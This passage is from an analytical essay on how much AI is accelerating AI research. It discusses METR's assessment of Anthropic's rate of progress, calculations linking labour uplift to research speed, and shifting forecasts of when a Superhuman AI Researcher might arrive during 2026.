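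Faster coding may also just move the delay elsewhere. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which teams using coding agents wrote more code without finishing more software, because people's reviews of the code took up the time the agents saved. A reader of Kwa's note similarly described a team that could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. In the AI Futures Model, this would be a rise in N with no rise in T.

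### Measuring the pace of one laboratory

A different approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

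Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The AI Futures Project treats each point on the index as a constant percentage gain in effective compute, so points per year measure a growth rate. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that the rate rose 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

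Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's reasons are mostly secret, as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping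 competitors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's estimates that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The figure matches a simple calculation: the new pace is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. Running Greenblatt's formula backwards then gives the labour uplift that each of METR's estimates would require:

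| Rise in pace | Part due to AI (80%) | Pace of software research | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 8.7-fold |

Each step that shrinks a speed-up between labour and progress magnifies it, and any error in it, when we infer labour uplift from progress. METR's main estimate is consistent with Anthropic's survey result of 4, but the low end of METR's range is consistent with almost no labour uplift. The 80% figure is also uncertain. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold rise, it would account for a 1.45-fold rise, and the required uplift would be about 2.5.

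Cotra (2026) gives higher figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She weights labour and experiment compute equally, so labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in software research. A speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and sustaining the new pace then takes more and more labour.

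That adjustment follows from the Jones equation, in which a single jump in R raises the growth rate only temporarily. How large the adjustment should be after a few months of faster progress depends on β, and her figure of 10 is a rough guess. Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12, which she finds surprisingly close. An uplift of 12 would make AI progress almost three times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, which does not account for the boost to growth being temporary. That is well above METR's main estimate. Either ideas are already quickly becoming harder to find, or staff are reporting something closer to uplift on new tasks.

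A one-off jump and a faster trend also look alike over a single year. A jump would be a level effect, so extrapolating it as a trend would give a date that is much too early. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off improvement with Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. He argues that the company's internal models rule this out, because adding the latest one raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

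### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The *AI 2027* model predicted full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model predicted it three to five years later, mainly because it predicted less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and to a lesser extent because of new data.

At first the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast recent trend, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a change based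 purely on judgement.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August the forecasters therefore gave most weight to coding uplift. In its simplest form, the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which means that the time until an Automated Coder is:

doubling time × log₂[(uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

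With Kokotajlo's values this is 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months. The doubling time of 5 months was cautious. Anthropic's two surveys imply about 2 months, or 3.5 after allowing for Mythos Preview being further ahead than the usual trend. Here is how the date depends on present uplift, counting from August 2026 and keeping 20 as the final value:

| Present coding uplift | If uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
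|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | Early 2029 |
| 1.2 | Spring 2029 | Summer 2028 |
| 2 | Spring 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 4 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2027 |

In the first column, the dates based on METR's trial (top row) and Anthropic's survey (bottom row) are more than two and a half years apart. The forecasters were somewhat reassured that the methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

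The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than the previous ones. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's original scenario. By summer they put it at about 75%. At that point Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the forecasters, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

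### What the November forecast depends on

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* appeared on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. All its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the world was behind that scenario in the summary's broader comparison.

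They call METR's assessment the largest single reason for the change. Several methods contributed to the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the improvement in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extend labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's automation figures |
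| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | The speed-up of 1.7, with or without self-reports |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimates |

Without METR's assessment, the self-reports and automation figures would still give late 2027 to mid-2028. But both of these sources also come from Anthropic, so they do little to show whether other companies are accelerating or whether the same bias affects every measure.

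The earliest date has the weakest support. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that reached that speed-up. In a typical one, AI systems already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026, which helps explain why the rest of the automation follows so quickly. When the forecasters also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2, the dates moved later.

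The model gave this observation such a low probability that the result is as much a reason to doubt the model as to trust the few simulations consistent with the observation. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Alternatively, METR's main estimate may be too high. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. If METR's alternative estimate of 1.4 is correct and AI caused 80% of the rise, the speed-up is about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range and much less surprising.

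Still, every central estimate in METR's assessment indicates some acceleration, and METR staff who saw the hidden evidence judged that a doubling was likely. A forecast without any acceleration would be hard to defend. The gap between 1.3 and 1.7 is a good reason to give February 2027 less weight than the later dates.

### What laboratories would need to publish

Small differences in wording can matter when a company has promised to act at a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated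 a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Greenblatt wants companies to publish the exact survey question and how long staff spent answering it. He would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. He would also prefer an outside body to run the survey. He asks companies to give their own best estimate in precise terms too, for example how many times faster the whole staff would have to work to do as well without AI.

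A company could use the inequality from Cunningham and Whitfill to check such an estimate. It could time staff on a sample of last year's tasks, with and without AI, and separately ask how long this year's tasks would have taken without AI. The speedup on last year's tasks would be a lower limit on the uplift in value, and the speedup on this year's tasks would be an upper limit, although the upper limit would still rely on people's guesses.

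The share of time that researchers spend coding would be easy to report and very informative. In Kwa's model, an eightfold increase in code output could come from a 23-fold coding speed-up with coding falling to 17% of working time, or from a 4.8-fold speed-up with coding rising to 83%. Both give nearly the same uplift today, but they imply very different values of σ, and therefore different gains from the next improvement in coding. Kwa also wants a measure of code output that accounts for quality and wordiness.

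Converting any of these figures into the pace of progress also requires knowing how much experiment compute has grown and how much of the progress came from larger training runs. METR saw data on training compute at Anthropic, but outsiders who want to check the conversion still have to use Greenblatt's guesses of 0.55 and two thirds.
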